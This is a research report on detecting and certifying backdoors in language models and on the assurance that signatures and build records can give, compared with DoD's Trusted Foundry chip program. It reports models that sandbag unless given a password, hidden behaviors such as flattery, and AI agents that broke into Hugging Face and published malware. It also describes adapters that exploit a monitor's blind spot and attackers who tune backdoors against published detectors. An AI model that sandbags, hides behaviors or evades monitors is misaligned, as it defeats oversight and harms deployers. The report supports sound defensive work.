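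Those exclusions cover much of what a deployer would worry about. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses a test model that answers every question normally but, after a trigger, adds a fact about whales. Its answers would still differ from question to question, so a check for identical responses would probably detect little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central premise on a model that reacts to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used simpler sampling than Microsoft's scanner and left out its later steps, but it suggests that leaks are much rarer when the trigger is a topic and a tone rather than a fixed string.

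### Reading the model's internal activity

Activations are the intermediate numbers that each layer of a model calculates as it processes text. An anomaly detector learns what activations or attention look like on ordinary prompts and flags prompts that produce something unusual. A probe is a small classifier that detects one pattern in the activations, such as the pattern that precedes bad behavior.

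Both need access to the model's internals while it runs, and both depend on triggered behavior producing different activations from ordinary behavior. They classify individual prompts, which limits their use in certification because a laboratory that doesn't have the trigger has no triggered prompt to test. They are better suited to monitoring, where a bank could check the activations each time its agent reads an invoice.

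In the best-known probe result, from 2024, Anthropic recorded the activations of the backdoored models from its *Sleeper Agents* (2024) on generic pairs of text in which the model answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The difference between the activations for the two answers gave a direction, and the probe measured how far each new prompt moved the model along it. Without any information about the trigger or the planted behavior, such probes distinguished prompts that would set off the behavior from those that would not, with AUCs above 0.99. They worked across several base models, triggers and training methods.

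Later tests suggest this result is less general than it first appeared. Reese and colleagues also found that probes can detect backdoors in language models, but the probes' performance depended significantly on how the experimenters had inserted the backdoor. In a blind exercise described below, probes correctly flagged one deceptive model across many tasks but also raised false alarms on honest models with harmless quirks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the 2024 result may not hold for other model families, or against an attacker who trains a model to evade a known probe.

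A probe that detects a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, and these features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But some of the features that detected the trigger did not control the language switch.

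### Comparing a model with its base

A deployer that downloads a fine-tuned version of a well-known model can usually download the original too and look for a backdoor in the differences between the two. This method requires both sets of weights and may produce a list of likely trigger words or a description of what the fine-tuning was about.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method of the first kind. It ranks every token in a vocabulary of 49,152 by how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's handling of it. The experiments used 23 trigger designs, with harmless decoy phrases that shared parts of the trigger. An early version of the method recovered the trigger in 8 of 12 cases against three attackers who tried to hide the signal. An improved version recovered it in all 12 and ranked it first in the four that the early version missed.

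These results are strong, but all of the models had small, recent changes. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject alters a small and fairly readable part of a model, so its traces may be easier to find than those spread through a long training run. Like any comparison with a reference, the method also assumes that the base model is clean.

### What the TrojAI program found

The largest organized test of detectors was TrojAI, started in 2020 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Research teams submitted detectors to a server at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran them on models the teams had never seen. The program began with image classifiers and later added language models, game-playing systems and malware detectors.

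Most teams settled on one of two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models, but it has to learn from a collection of reference models, and its signal weakens as models grow. Trigger reconstruction takes more computing power but did better in the later rounds. In the main language-model round, in April 2024, detectors from four teams reached an AUC of 1.00.

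A perfect score on the official test may not carry over to less reliable backdoors. In that test, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 NIST models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, less reliable backdoors had made little difference to the results. Missing these backdoors matters because a thief can use even an unreliable trigger by trying it repeatedly.

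Detectors often fit too closely to the models they were trained on, and many that did well in one round did poorly on models from another. False alarms persisted throughout, partly because of what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and this shortcut can act like a trigger although nobody planted it. An attacker who discovers the shortcut may be able to exploit it, so a bank would want to know about it, but a certificate that ruled out only deliberate tampering would not cover it.

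The final report, dated January 2026, calls large language models an "unsolved security challenge" and says that traditional detection fails on them because there are so many possible inputs and new triggers are so subtle. It leaves agents and larger models, such as those with more than 7 billion parameters, to future research. It also advises organizations to have a dedicated testing team or a certification body examine models before using them in critical systems. The program's experience especially supports the part of this advice about testing detectors on models that the detectors' developers have not seen.

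### Auditing by people and AI agents

Auditors receive a model and try to work out what is wrong with it by talking to it, measuring its internals and sometimes training it further. They can look for more than one kind of trace, and they report a hypothesis with supporting evidence. Auditing requires the fewest assumptions about the attacker, but the result depends on the auditors' skill and time.

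In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of the four teams investigating a model found the hidden objective it had been given. Later that year, the UK AI Security Institute ran a harder exercise in which only some of the models had the behaviour being sought. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models with 70 billion parameters each. Two of them were "sandbagging", or deliberately performing below their ability on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion.

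The auditors spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompting and probes, and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, still worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues point out that five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate an error rate. But a certification laboratory would also encounter models that behave strangely for harmless reasons, which the earlier experiment didn't test.

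AI agents can repeat an audit many times. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or secretly favoring one country's interests, and not to confess to it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses at the hidden behavior and counted as a success if any of them was right.

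With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less and sometimes led the agent to follow false leads. The success rate also depended heavily on how the behavior got into the model. Averaged across tools, it was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest.

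One of the behaviors closely resembled a backdoor: the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. When a tool made the model write the users' messages itself, some of the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. By following that clue, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one group of models and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner also relies on models leaking clues to their backdoors in the text they generate.

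More capable agents may well do better. But every model in AuditBench had a planted behavior, so its success rates don't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. No detector has yet demonstrated accuracy this good on a broad range of language models. A model-sharing site runs the hypothetical detector on 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors.

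| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

If 10 of 10,000 models have backdoors, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags about 100 clean models, only about 8% of its alarms are correct. Clean models are so common that even a small error rate among them produces far more alarms than the backdoors do. The rate of 10 in 10,000 is hypothetical because nobody knows the real one. If backdoors are rarer, an even smaller share of alarms will be correct.

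The burden of those 100 false alarms depends on what the detector reports. If it supplies a suspected trigger, an analyst can type it in and perhaps find out within an hour whether the alarm is false. With only a score, the deployer has to choose between a long investigation and rejecting a model that is probably fine.

A pass also lowers the chance that a given model has a backdoor, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. That improvement depends on the detector's 90% catch rate. If the scan can't detect a particular kind of backdoor, a pass doesn't change the risk from that kind.

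### When the attacker knows the detector

A detector's catch rate is an average over the attacks in a test set. It predicts performance on future attacks only if they resemble those in the set, and attackers have a strong incentive to make theirs different. An attacker can download a published detector, run it on backdoored models before release, and discard the versions it flags. The attacker's models that reach a bank will then be ones the detector misses. A detector that catches 90% of backdoors in a laboratory could therefore miss nearly all of those planted by attackers who tested their models against it.

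Attackers trying to evade a particular detector have often succeeded, including in Taylor and colleagues' exercise. Published detectors are still useful because they stop careless attackers and make attacks harder for others. But a certificate that reported a catch rate would also have to describe the attacks used to measure it and state whether the attackers knew about the detector.

### Does further training remove a suspected behavior?

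A deployer that can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to remove one with further training, which sometimes works but not reliably. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor that partly survived ordinary fine-tuning, while Huang and colleagues removed nearly all of theirs by deliberate cleaning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites another method, targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal in the models tested without knowledge of the trigger.

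Taylor and colleagues report the most encouraging result. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training on other tasks did not work, and neither did training the models not to refuse requests. Training on the test task sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

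A bank shouldn't expect the same success with a payment backdoor. The sandbagging models behaved badly unless the prompt contained the password, so training on any ordinary example of the task directly corrected the bad behavior. A model with a payment backdoor already handles ordinary invoices correctly, so training on more of them is unlikely to change what it does when the trigger appears.

Reese and colleagues regard completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem, even when the defender knows it exists. Their program's methods made triggers work less often, but defenders could not be certain that nothing remained. A deployer who doesn't have the trigger cannot directly test whether the training removed the backdoor, and has to rely on the same detectors that were inconclusive before.

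## What do signatures, training records and cryptographic proofs establish?

Besides running tests and detectors on a finished model, a deployer can ask for evidence of where the model came from and how its developer made it. A digital signature is the simplest such evidence and takes one command to check. A mathematical proof that the developer trained the model as described requires the most computation, too much to be practical yet for a large language model.

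### Checking a signature

A bank can detect a swapped file by comparing its cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, with the one the developer published. But an attacker who can replace the file on a download page can often replace the hash next to it. A signature solves this problem because the attacker would need the developer's private key to forge one.

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists every file in the release with its hash and signs the list. The list can include the tokenizer, configuration files and datasets as well as the weights, so swapping the tokenizer invalidates the signature, just as changing a weight does.

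To check a model, the bank gives a free program the model's folder, the signature file and the name or certificate of the expected signer. The program recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature. The bank has to specify the signer because anyone can produce a valid signature. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives the certificate fingerprints that must appear during the check for recent Granite models, and the email identity that must have signed older versions. IBM still calls model signing experimental and warns that updates may break it.

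The email identity works through Sigstore, a free signing service. The developer logs in, and Sigstore ties a short-lived key to that login and records the signature in a public log, as *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes. Developers don't have to guard a key for years, which removes a common cause of signing failures. In two large software registries, problems such as expired or missing keys caused more than 99% of signing failures in 2023.

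A successful signature check proves to anyone who trusts the signer's key or login that the files are the ones the signer signed. Google (2025) describes this as assurance that an application uses "exactly the model that was created by the developers."

Suppose a developer trains a payments model to redirect money whenever an invoice contains a certain phrase. The developer hashes the files, signs the list of hashes with its real key and uploads everything. A bank downloads the model, runs the check and sees "Verification succeeded." The message is correct because the files are the developer's and nobody has altered them, but the model still contains the backdoor. Signing protects against someone who tampers with a model after its release, but not against a dishonest or compromised developer, who can also produce a valid signature.

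This has already happened with ordinary software. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders added a backdoor to a network management product before its maker signed the update. The altered code went undetected for months, partly because it had a valid signature (Pearcy, 2025, *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*). Pearcy's company, HiddenLayer, helped develop the signing standard and sells a scanner, so it has an interest in arguing that buyers need both signing and scanning, but the example still supports that argument.

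### Who signs, and what they sign

Few publishers signed their models in 2023. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, counted 2.02 million commits, or recorded changes, to models on Hugging Face that year. About 1,240 had signatures, and only 296 of those were valid. On Maven Central, a registry for Java software that requires signatures, 97.1% of files had one. Across the four registries, the registries' own rules had a large effect on signing rates, but news of major attacks had no visible effect.

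Some large publishers have started signing their models since then. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. Google tested automatic signing on Kaggle, its model-sharing site, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). But Hugging Face alone lists nearly 3 million models, most from much smaller publishers.

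It also matters who signed a model. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta. If NVIDIA signed those files, the badge shows that they match what NVIDIA published, but the bank still has to trust that NVIDIA took the right files from Meta. In the Kaggle test, the site signed each model during upload, using the uploader's account identity. Publishers don't have to do anything extra, but a thief who logs in to the account also gets a valid signature. Schorlemmer and colleagues point out that when a registry does the signing, users can't detect malicious changes made while the registry was handling the files.

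In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal computing clusters. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to July 9–13 and attributes it to OpenAI models. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence that anyone had altered public models. If a model's developer had signed it with a key that Hugging Face never held, a bank could confirm that its own copy was unaltered without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

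Many signatures also cover only part of the release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through the templates and settings around a model, which people often edit after the weights are signed. Signing the whole release and checking it each time the model runs would stop the attack, but this is rare on open model sites.

Signatures leave a bigger gap with quantized copies, because the developer usually signs the original weights and somebody else makes the smaller copy that people run. Whoever makes the copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't prove the copy was made from the original, and a dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored copy. To prove where the copy came from, someone else has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

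In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), Liu and Tsai checked whether 198 of the most popular repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face published enough information to reproduce their files. None recorded everything needed. The missing item was always the computing environment (the compiler, processor type and rounding settings). In a closer trial on four repositories, the published information did not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight files they tried were reproduced bit for bit. One compiler setting also made the output identical on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

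Publishers could make quantized copies checkable with little effort. Until they do, a bank can download the signed original and quantize it in-house. Neither approach protects against a malicious original, because a conversion done without tampering still reproduces whatever the developer put in it.

### File formats, inventories and build records

Even when a weights file holds only numbers, the files around it can contain a program. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog found in November 2026. An AI agent published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model, with a configuration file that directed the loading software to the attacker's code. That code stole credentials before the software had read any weights, but it ran only if the user had allowed the software to run code supplied with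 the model. A few hours later, the same account published a model repository that contained no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all the repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

Refusing such code is sensible but not always enough. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws in this popular library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded the repository. Safe formats and loading software also don't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves.

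A bill of materials for AI is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets, software and licenses. If researchers discover that a dataset contains planted text, a hospital with accurate lists can quickly find out which of its systems depend on that dataset. A bank could also use a list to discover that its supplier's "own" model is a renamed version of someone else's.

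Current AI bills of materials are often incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated these lists automatically for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Every list had the required fields, which do little more than identify the model, but information about limitations, safety risks and responsible use was often missing. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes the machine-readable records that IBM released for Granite 4.0 as only a first step toward a full bill of materials. An automatic tool can only collect what the publisher has written, so if the publisher leaves out a poisoned dataset, the list will still look complete.

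Build records go further by documenting how a file was produced. The best-known framework is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its records list the build system, its instructions and settings, and the hash of every component. At the lowest level, the producer only has to supply such a record. The next level requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record, and the one above it also requires the service to isolate each build so that the people who start it can't forge the record.

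For a model, the build is the training run. The record would list the computing cluster, the training code, the settings and the hashes of the datasets. It would prove to anyone who trusts the cluster's operator that these weights came from that run. This would help protect against an employee who swaps the final file, because the substitute would not match the record. But if the training data included 250 poisoned documents, the record would not reveal them, because it would contain the correct hash of the poisoned dataset. And if the developer trains on its own cluster, anyone relying on the record has to trust the developer.

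*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes build records and signatures as strong evidence of a file's identity and production history, but says they should not be treated as proof that a system is safe. The technology is also immature for models. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), there is not yet an efficient way to cryptographically link records about training data to the models trained on it. After even a small fine-tune, the publisher must measure and sign the entire model again.

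### Repeating the training

If a developer released all its data, code and settings, an outsider could in principle train the model again and compare the results. Volunteers run a similar check on ordinary software. Liu and Tsai note that when volunteers rebuild the packages of Debian, a free operating system, they get identical files for more than 96% of them.

Training is much harder to repeat exactly, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the calculations. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the chip, the software version or the timing of the run. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so tiny differences spread to all the weights.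 Liu and Tsai found that rounding settings changed the output even of quantization, which involves no training.

An outsider who retrains the model will probably get one that behaves similarly but has different weights throughout, so comparing the two files won't show whether anyone tampered with the downloaded one. Retraining would also cost roughly as much as the original training, which rules it out as a routine check on large models.

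If rerunning the published training process produced exactly the same weights, that would be strong evidence that nobody had edited them outside that process. The process itself could still be compromised, because poisoned training data would plant the same backdoor in the rerun, and so could tampered random numbers of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

If the training data is open, anyone can also search it for a trigger phrase that an incident has revealed and find out how the phrase got in, without retraining the model. IBM discloses the sources of Granite's training data, which helps a buyer judge them, but the buyer needs the text itself to search it or repeat the training.

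### Attested training

Secure hardware could remove the need to repeat the training. Some processors can isolate a program from everything else on the machine and sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The signing key belongs to the processor, so the developer can't simply sign a false statement.

Erfan and colleagues describe several systems built on this idea. AICert produces a hardware-signed record that links a model to its training configuration and the hashes of its datasets. Laminator produces hardware-backed statements about a model's properties, and Atlas uses secure hardware and a public log to document a model's life cycle. With such a record, a hospital could confirm that a supplier's adapter came from a named base model and a dataset with a known hash, without relying on the supplier's word.

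Training is harder to attest for whole language models because developers train them on many machines at once, and *Atlas* (2025) leaves coordinating secure hardware across several machines to future work. The hospital also has to trust the chip's maker. The US government has tried to address this problem for its own chips by accrediting suppliers. The hardware attests only to a dataset's hash, so somebody still has to examine the data.

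### Proof of training

Proof-of-training methods are meant to give buyers evidence they can check by calculation, so that they don't have to trust hardware. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that these methods are especially valuable for open models, which can pass through many hands. In one approach, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model during training, and a verifier reruns selected stretches of the training between them.

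Repeating only parts of a training run can miss a brief attack. Suppose a run has a million steps and an attacker tampers with 50 of them. A verifier who picks steps at random has to repeat about 60,000, or 6% of the run, for a 95% chance of catching at least one. The verifier also has to accept small differences caused by rounding, and a careful attacker can hide changes within them. Liu and Tsai measured this problem for quantization and found that, when they allowed for legitimate variation between computing environments, scattered tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could escape their statistical test. A targeted edit could evade it altogether.

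A second approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing private data or requiring the verifier to repeat the calculation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to fine-tuning. Its proofs cover which batches of data the developer used and how they changed the model, while separate records establish which datasets were eligible.

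Proofs of training are hard to produce because they require so much computation. Dahlem and Vieira note that it takes minutes to prove a single run of a reduced version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Training a modern model involves vastly more computation, so such tools are far from able to prove its full training. Proving the fine-tuning of a small adapter is more realistic. But even a perfect proof would only show that the developer trained on the data it declared. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* states, "Verification of training is hollow without credible claims about the data."

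### ServeGuard: a proof about the weights themselves

Dahlem and Vieira's ServeGuard, from September 2026, avoids most of this overhead by proving much less. It certifies only that an adapter's finished weights read no information beyond what is available to a declared public monitor, and it does not cover how the publisher trained the adapter.

The monitor here checks a model's activations for signs of trouble, but it records only certain combinations of them, so some changes don't alter its readings. In GPT-2, a monitor on one part of the attention mechanism can't detect changes in 640 of the 768 dimensions of the model's internal state. An adapter could respond to a signal in those dimensions without affecting anything the monitor records.

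Checking whether an adapter uses the blind spot doesn't reveal an attack, because harmless adapters use it heavily too. An ordinary trained adapter had 88% of its measured strength there, and a random one had 91%. Dahlem and Vieira therefore have the publisher build the adapter so that it can't read the blind spot.

The common type of adapter they study is the product of two small matrices. The read factor, A, determines which features of the internal state the adapter responds to, and the write factor, B, determines what it adds in response. The certificate proves the identity

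A = CM

where M is the monitor and C is any matrix the publisher chooses. In words, whatever the adapter reads can be calculated from the monitor's readings alone. If a signal makes no difference to M, it makes no difference to CM, and so the adapter can't react to it.

Suppose the internal state had only three numbers and the monitor measured only the first two. An adapter that computes twice the first number minus the second satisfies the identity. If the adapter also adds five times the third number, the identity fails, because no choice of C can recover the third number from the first two.

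The publisher can prove the identity without revealing A or C. It first publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes both matrices but hides them. A public rule then uses the commitment to generate ten random test vectors, which the publisher could not have known when it chose the matrices. The proof shows that A and CM give the same result on all ten. An adapter that violates the identity has about a 1 in 2^130 chance of passing per attempt. The verifier calculates M from the public base model, so the publisher can't substitute a weaker monitor.

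Producing a proof for one layer of a GPT-2-sized adapter took 6.4 seconds in the simplest version and 48 seconds in the version that also ties the proof to the hidden commitment. Checking it took 96 to 347 milliseconds. For all 12 layers of GPT-2, the full version took about nine minutes to prove and 4.1 seconds to check. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Dahlem and Vieira measured the size and shape of the monitor's blind spot, but not proof times. The restriction did little harm to ordinary performance. On a 500-million-parameter model, restricted adapters kept 98% to 99% of the improvement that unrestricted ones achieved on two instruction-following tasks.

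Secrecy is mainly useful to someone who doesn't receive the weights, such as a regulator or a bank's customer. A bank that runs the adapter can check the identity directly when it loads the file. ServeGuard's version of this check takes 31 milliseconds per layer. The first time, it takes another 1.2 seconds per layer to confirm that the file matches the commitment.

The certificate covers only what the adapter adds to one part of the attention mechanism. The base model must be public, and anything already hidden in it remains. The proof guarantees only that the adapter's inputs are visible to the monitor, so the monitor must also check for the right things.

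An adapter can satisfy all these conditions and still contain a backdoor. Dahlem and Vieira built such an adapter for GPT-2, which detected a trigger through features visible to the monitor. It passed both the proof and the loading check, yet it shifted the model's output seven times as much on the trigger as on other prompts. A certified payments adapter could likewise react to a phrase in an invoice. The certificate would guarantee that the phrase affected the monitor's readings, but the bank would still need a monitor that flagged those readings as a sign of fraud.

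## What did the Trusted Foundry program buy, and at what cost?

Signatures and training records still leave a deployer relying on the honesty of whoever trained the model. The US Department of Defense (DoD), now also called the Department of War, has long had a similar problem with computer chips. It can't fully inspect a finished chip for hidden additions, so in 2004 it began vetting the people and plants that make some of its chips. This program, called Trusted Foundry, is still running. (A foundry is a plant that manufactures chips, often to other companies' designs.)

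A hardware trojan is a circuit that someone secretly adds to or alters in a chip to do harm. Like a backdoor in model weights, it can stay inactive until a chosen signal arrives, so ordinary tests can miss it. It can also be tiny compared with the chip, which may contain billions of transistors. Analysts can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph its circuits, but this is slow and destroys the chip, and the result applies only to that sample.

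### How DoD came to depend on one supplier

The government first tried owning a chip plant. In 1990 the National Security Agency (NSA) opened a chip laboratory run by National Semiconductor, according to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025). The laboratory made chips only for the government, on secured federal land. *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* (Glum, 2024) says it closed because it became obsolete and cost too much to run and upgrade without commercial customers.

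In 2003, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trustworthy chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. DoD and the NSA set up Trusted Foundry the next year and turned to IBM. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes IBM as the only US-based company that could meet the two agencies' needs for advanced chips. IBM received one contract for access to its plant and another for security services. The access contract included shared production runs, which put several designs on one silicon wafer to split its cost.

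Starting in 2006, DoD also accredited suppliers of older technology. By August 2014 it had 64 accredited suppliers, but only IBM offered the leading-edge technology that DoD needed. Industry officials told GAO that defense contractors made little use of the other suppliers.

The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, warned in 2005 that DoD had no overall plan for its chip supply and dealt with problems only as they arose. In October 2014, IBM announced that it would stop making chips. It paid $1.5 billion to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with major investment from the United Arab Emirates, to take over the business. US regulators allowed the deal on the condition that a board of approved US citizens oversee the defense contracts. When the companies completed the transfer in July 2015, GAO found no near-term alternative to the plants that DoD had relied on for a decade.

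In 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing chips beyond its 12-nanometer generation because newer generations, which have smaller numbers, would have required billions of dollars in investment. By then, production of the most advanced chips was concentrated in Taiwan and South Korea. The program accredited only companies fully owned and operating in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, so DoD lost trusted access to the newest technology.

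In September 2023, DoD gave GlobalFoundries a new ten-year, $3.1 billion contract for chips of the 12-nanometer generation and older. In 2024, it awarded Intel $3 billion for advanced chips under a program called Secure Enclave. Blessing warns that DoD is still unprepared for decisions Intel may make for commercial reasons.

DoD is now looking for more suppliers. In July 2026 it invited bids for contracts with several US foundries, worth up to $500 million in total, as Jamison (2026) reports in *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*. The same month, Intel completed a defense-backed prototype program tied to its advanced 18A process, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program*.

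### What accreditation checks

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a DoD agency, accredits the suppliers and audits them against written criteria. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence that comes from assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. The supplier's staff and premises need security clearances. The supplier must also maintain a chain of custody for each chip and protect it from tampering and reverse engineering.

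Accreditation applies to how a supplier works, not to a particular chip. DMEA accredits companies in eight areas: design, combining orders, brokering, making masks (the stencils that print circuits), manufacturing wafers, further processing, packaging and testing. A chip may pass through several companies between design and delivery, so a contractor that wants the whole chain covered needs an accredited supplier at each step.

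The rule requiring accredited suppliers applies only to certain systems, and only to chips that are custom-designed, custom-made or tailored for a specific military use. Most chips in defense systems are standard commercial products, which the rule doesn't cover. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), a review led by the Air Force's chief scientist, found that the "vast majority" of DoD's chip purchases did not use the trusted supply chain.

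Blessing found that DoD has often waived the rule to save money or time. Since February 2024, the head of the military service or agency concerned has had to approve any use of a non-accredited supplier. Accreditation lets a supplier compete for orders but doesn't guarantee any.

### What the program cost

The program's budget line gives a partial account of its purchases and costs. The figures below come from the Defense Logistics Agency's *Microelectronics Technology Development and Support (DMEA)* (2014) and the 2019 budget document of the same name.

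| Fiscal year | Trusted Foundry budget line |
|---|---|
| 2013 | $33.3 million |
| 2014 | $34.7 million |
| 2015 (request) | $27.2 million |
| 2018 | $129.2 million |
| 2019 | $121.1 million |
| 2020 (request) | $92.7 million |

The earlier figures understate the cost because the NSA paid part of it. The NSA transferred the whole program to DoD in 2016, which probably explains some of the later increase. Congress also added $30 million in each of 2018 and 2019, and some of that money went toward access to a newer GlobalFoundries plant. None of these figures is the full price of the chips, because the weapons programs that order them pay for production.

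The 2023 contract averages $310 million a year if the government spends all of it. That money buys chips and access to design tools as well as security, so it doesn't measure the cost of security alone. Coleman's panel found estimates of $200 million to $5 billion for adding a process for classified work to a commercial plant, and considered none of them credible without further analysis.

Part of the expense comes from DoD's small orders. Defense accounts for less than 0.1% of the world chip market, and foundries make their money from long production runs for consumer products. DoD also needs some parts for decades after commercial customers have stopped buying them. Shared wafers reduce the cost of small orders but give a foundry little reason to plan its business around the military.

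The restrictions also caused delays. A program to build new military GPS receivers needed chip technology that no accredited supplier offered. DoD officials at first refused to exempt the program from the rule. The program's staff then had to show that other safeguards could protect the chips in a commercial plant, and officials accepted this as a pilot. According to Coleman, getting access to the technology took more than two years.

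### Did it keep malicious chips out?

Glum, who wants to expand the program, reports that no known malicious part has come from an accredited supplier in more than 15 years. Vetting may have deterred attackers, or nobody may have tried. An attack may also have succeeded unnoticed, since a well-made trojan is designed to avoid detection.

DoD has published little that would help decide between these explanations. The 2019 budget document lists only "N/A" under "Performance Metrics" for Trusted Foundry. Blessing found no public performance indicators for the use of trusted chips. To estimate how many attacks the program prevented, DoD would need to know how often attackers tried and how often they succeeded at comparable plants outside the program.

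DMEA advertises that trusted suppliers prevent tampering, but Coleman's panel described Trusted Foundry as mainly a system for keeping secrets, which assumes without checking that good commercial practice keeps chips intact. The panel thought it reasonable to assume that cleared employees had not sabotaged production, but "impossible to prove". A clearance makes a disloyal employee less likely, but it doesn't show what an employee did to a particular batch.

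The panel also concluded that past efforts had concentrated on the wrong stages. It rated mask and wafer making in the most advanced plants as the least vulnerable part of a chip's life, because an attacker would find it extremely difficult to alter the chip or the process undetected. It rated design, verification, packaging, testing and configuration as the riskiest stages. Even an honest foundry will manufacture a trojan that is already in the design. DMEA accredits companies for some of these riskier stages, so the panel's criticism applies mainly to the large foundry contracts.

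The program met some of DoD's needs. It let the military order small quantities of custom chips and keep classified designs secret, and it placed independent assessors inside commercial companies. It was least successful at guaranteeing supply, which DMEA also lists among the program's promises, because vetting IBM's staff could not stop IBM from leaving the business.

### Evidence from untrusted plants

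DoD has since developed a second approach, which relies on data about how a chip was made. Modern plants already record each step in great detail to control quality. If a batch of military wafers sits idle for several hours without explanation, someone may have had an opportunity to tamper with it. Analysts can also check whether the plant treated the batch differently from others or made more chips than the customer ordered. DoD first called this "quantifiable assurance", a name that Coleman's panel rejected because evidence can support confidence in a chip but can't measure that confidence.

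A pilot project tried the approach on three military chip designs from the defense contractors BAE and Raytheon. Intel made two of them and GlobalFoundries the third. The companies were already collecting nearly all the data DoD wanted, and the pilot found vulnerabilities that had gone undetected. But the companies compiled the data by hand and in different formats, and licensing terms restricted who could see some of it. The panel compared the analysis to looking for small needles in large haystacks. The pilot covered only the lowest of three planned levels of assurance, and its review of the manufacturing data was unfinished when the panel reported.

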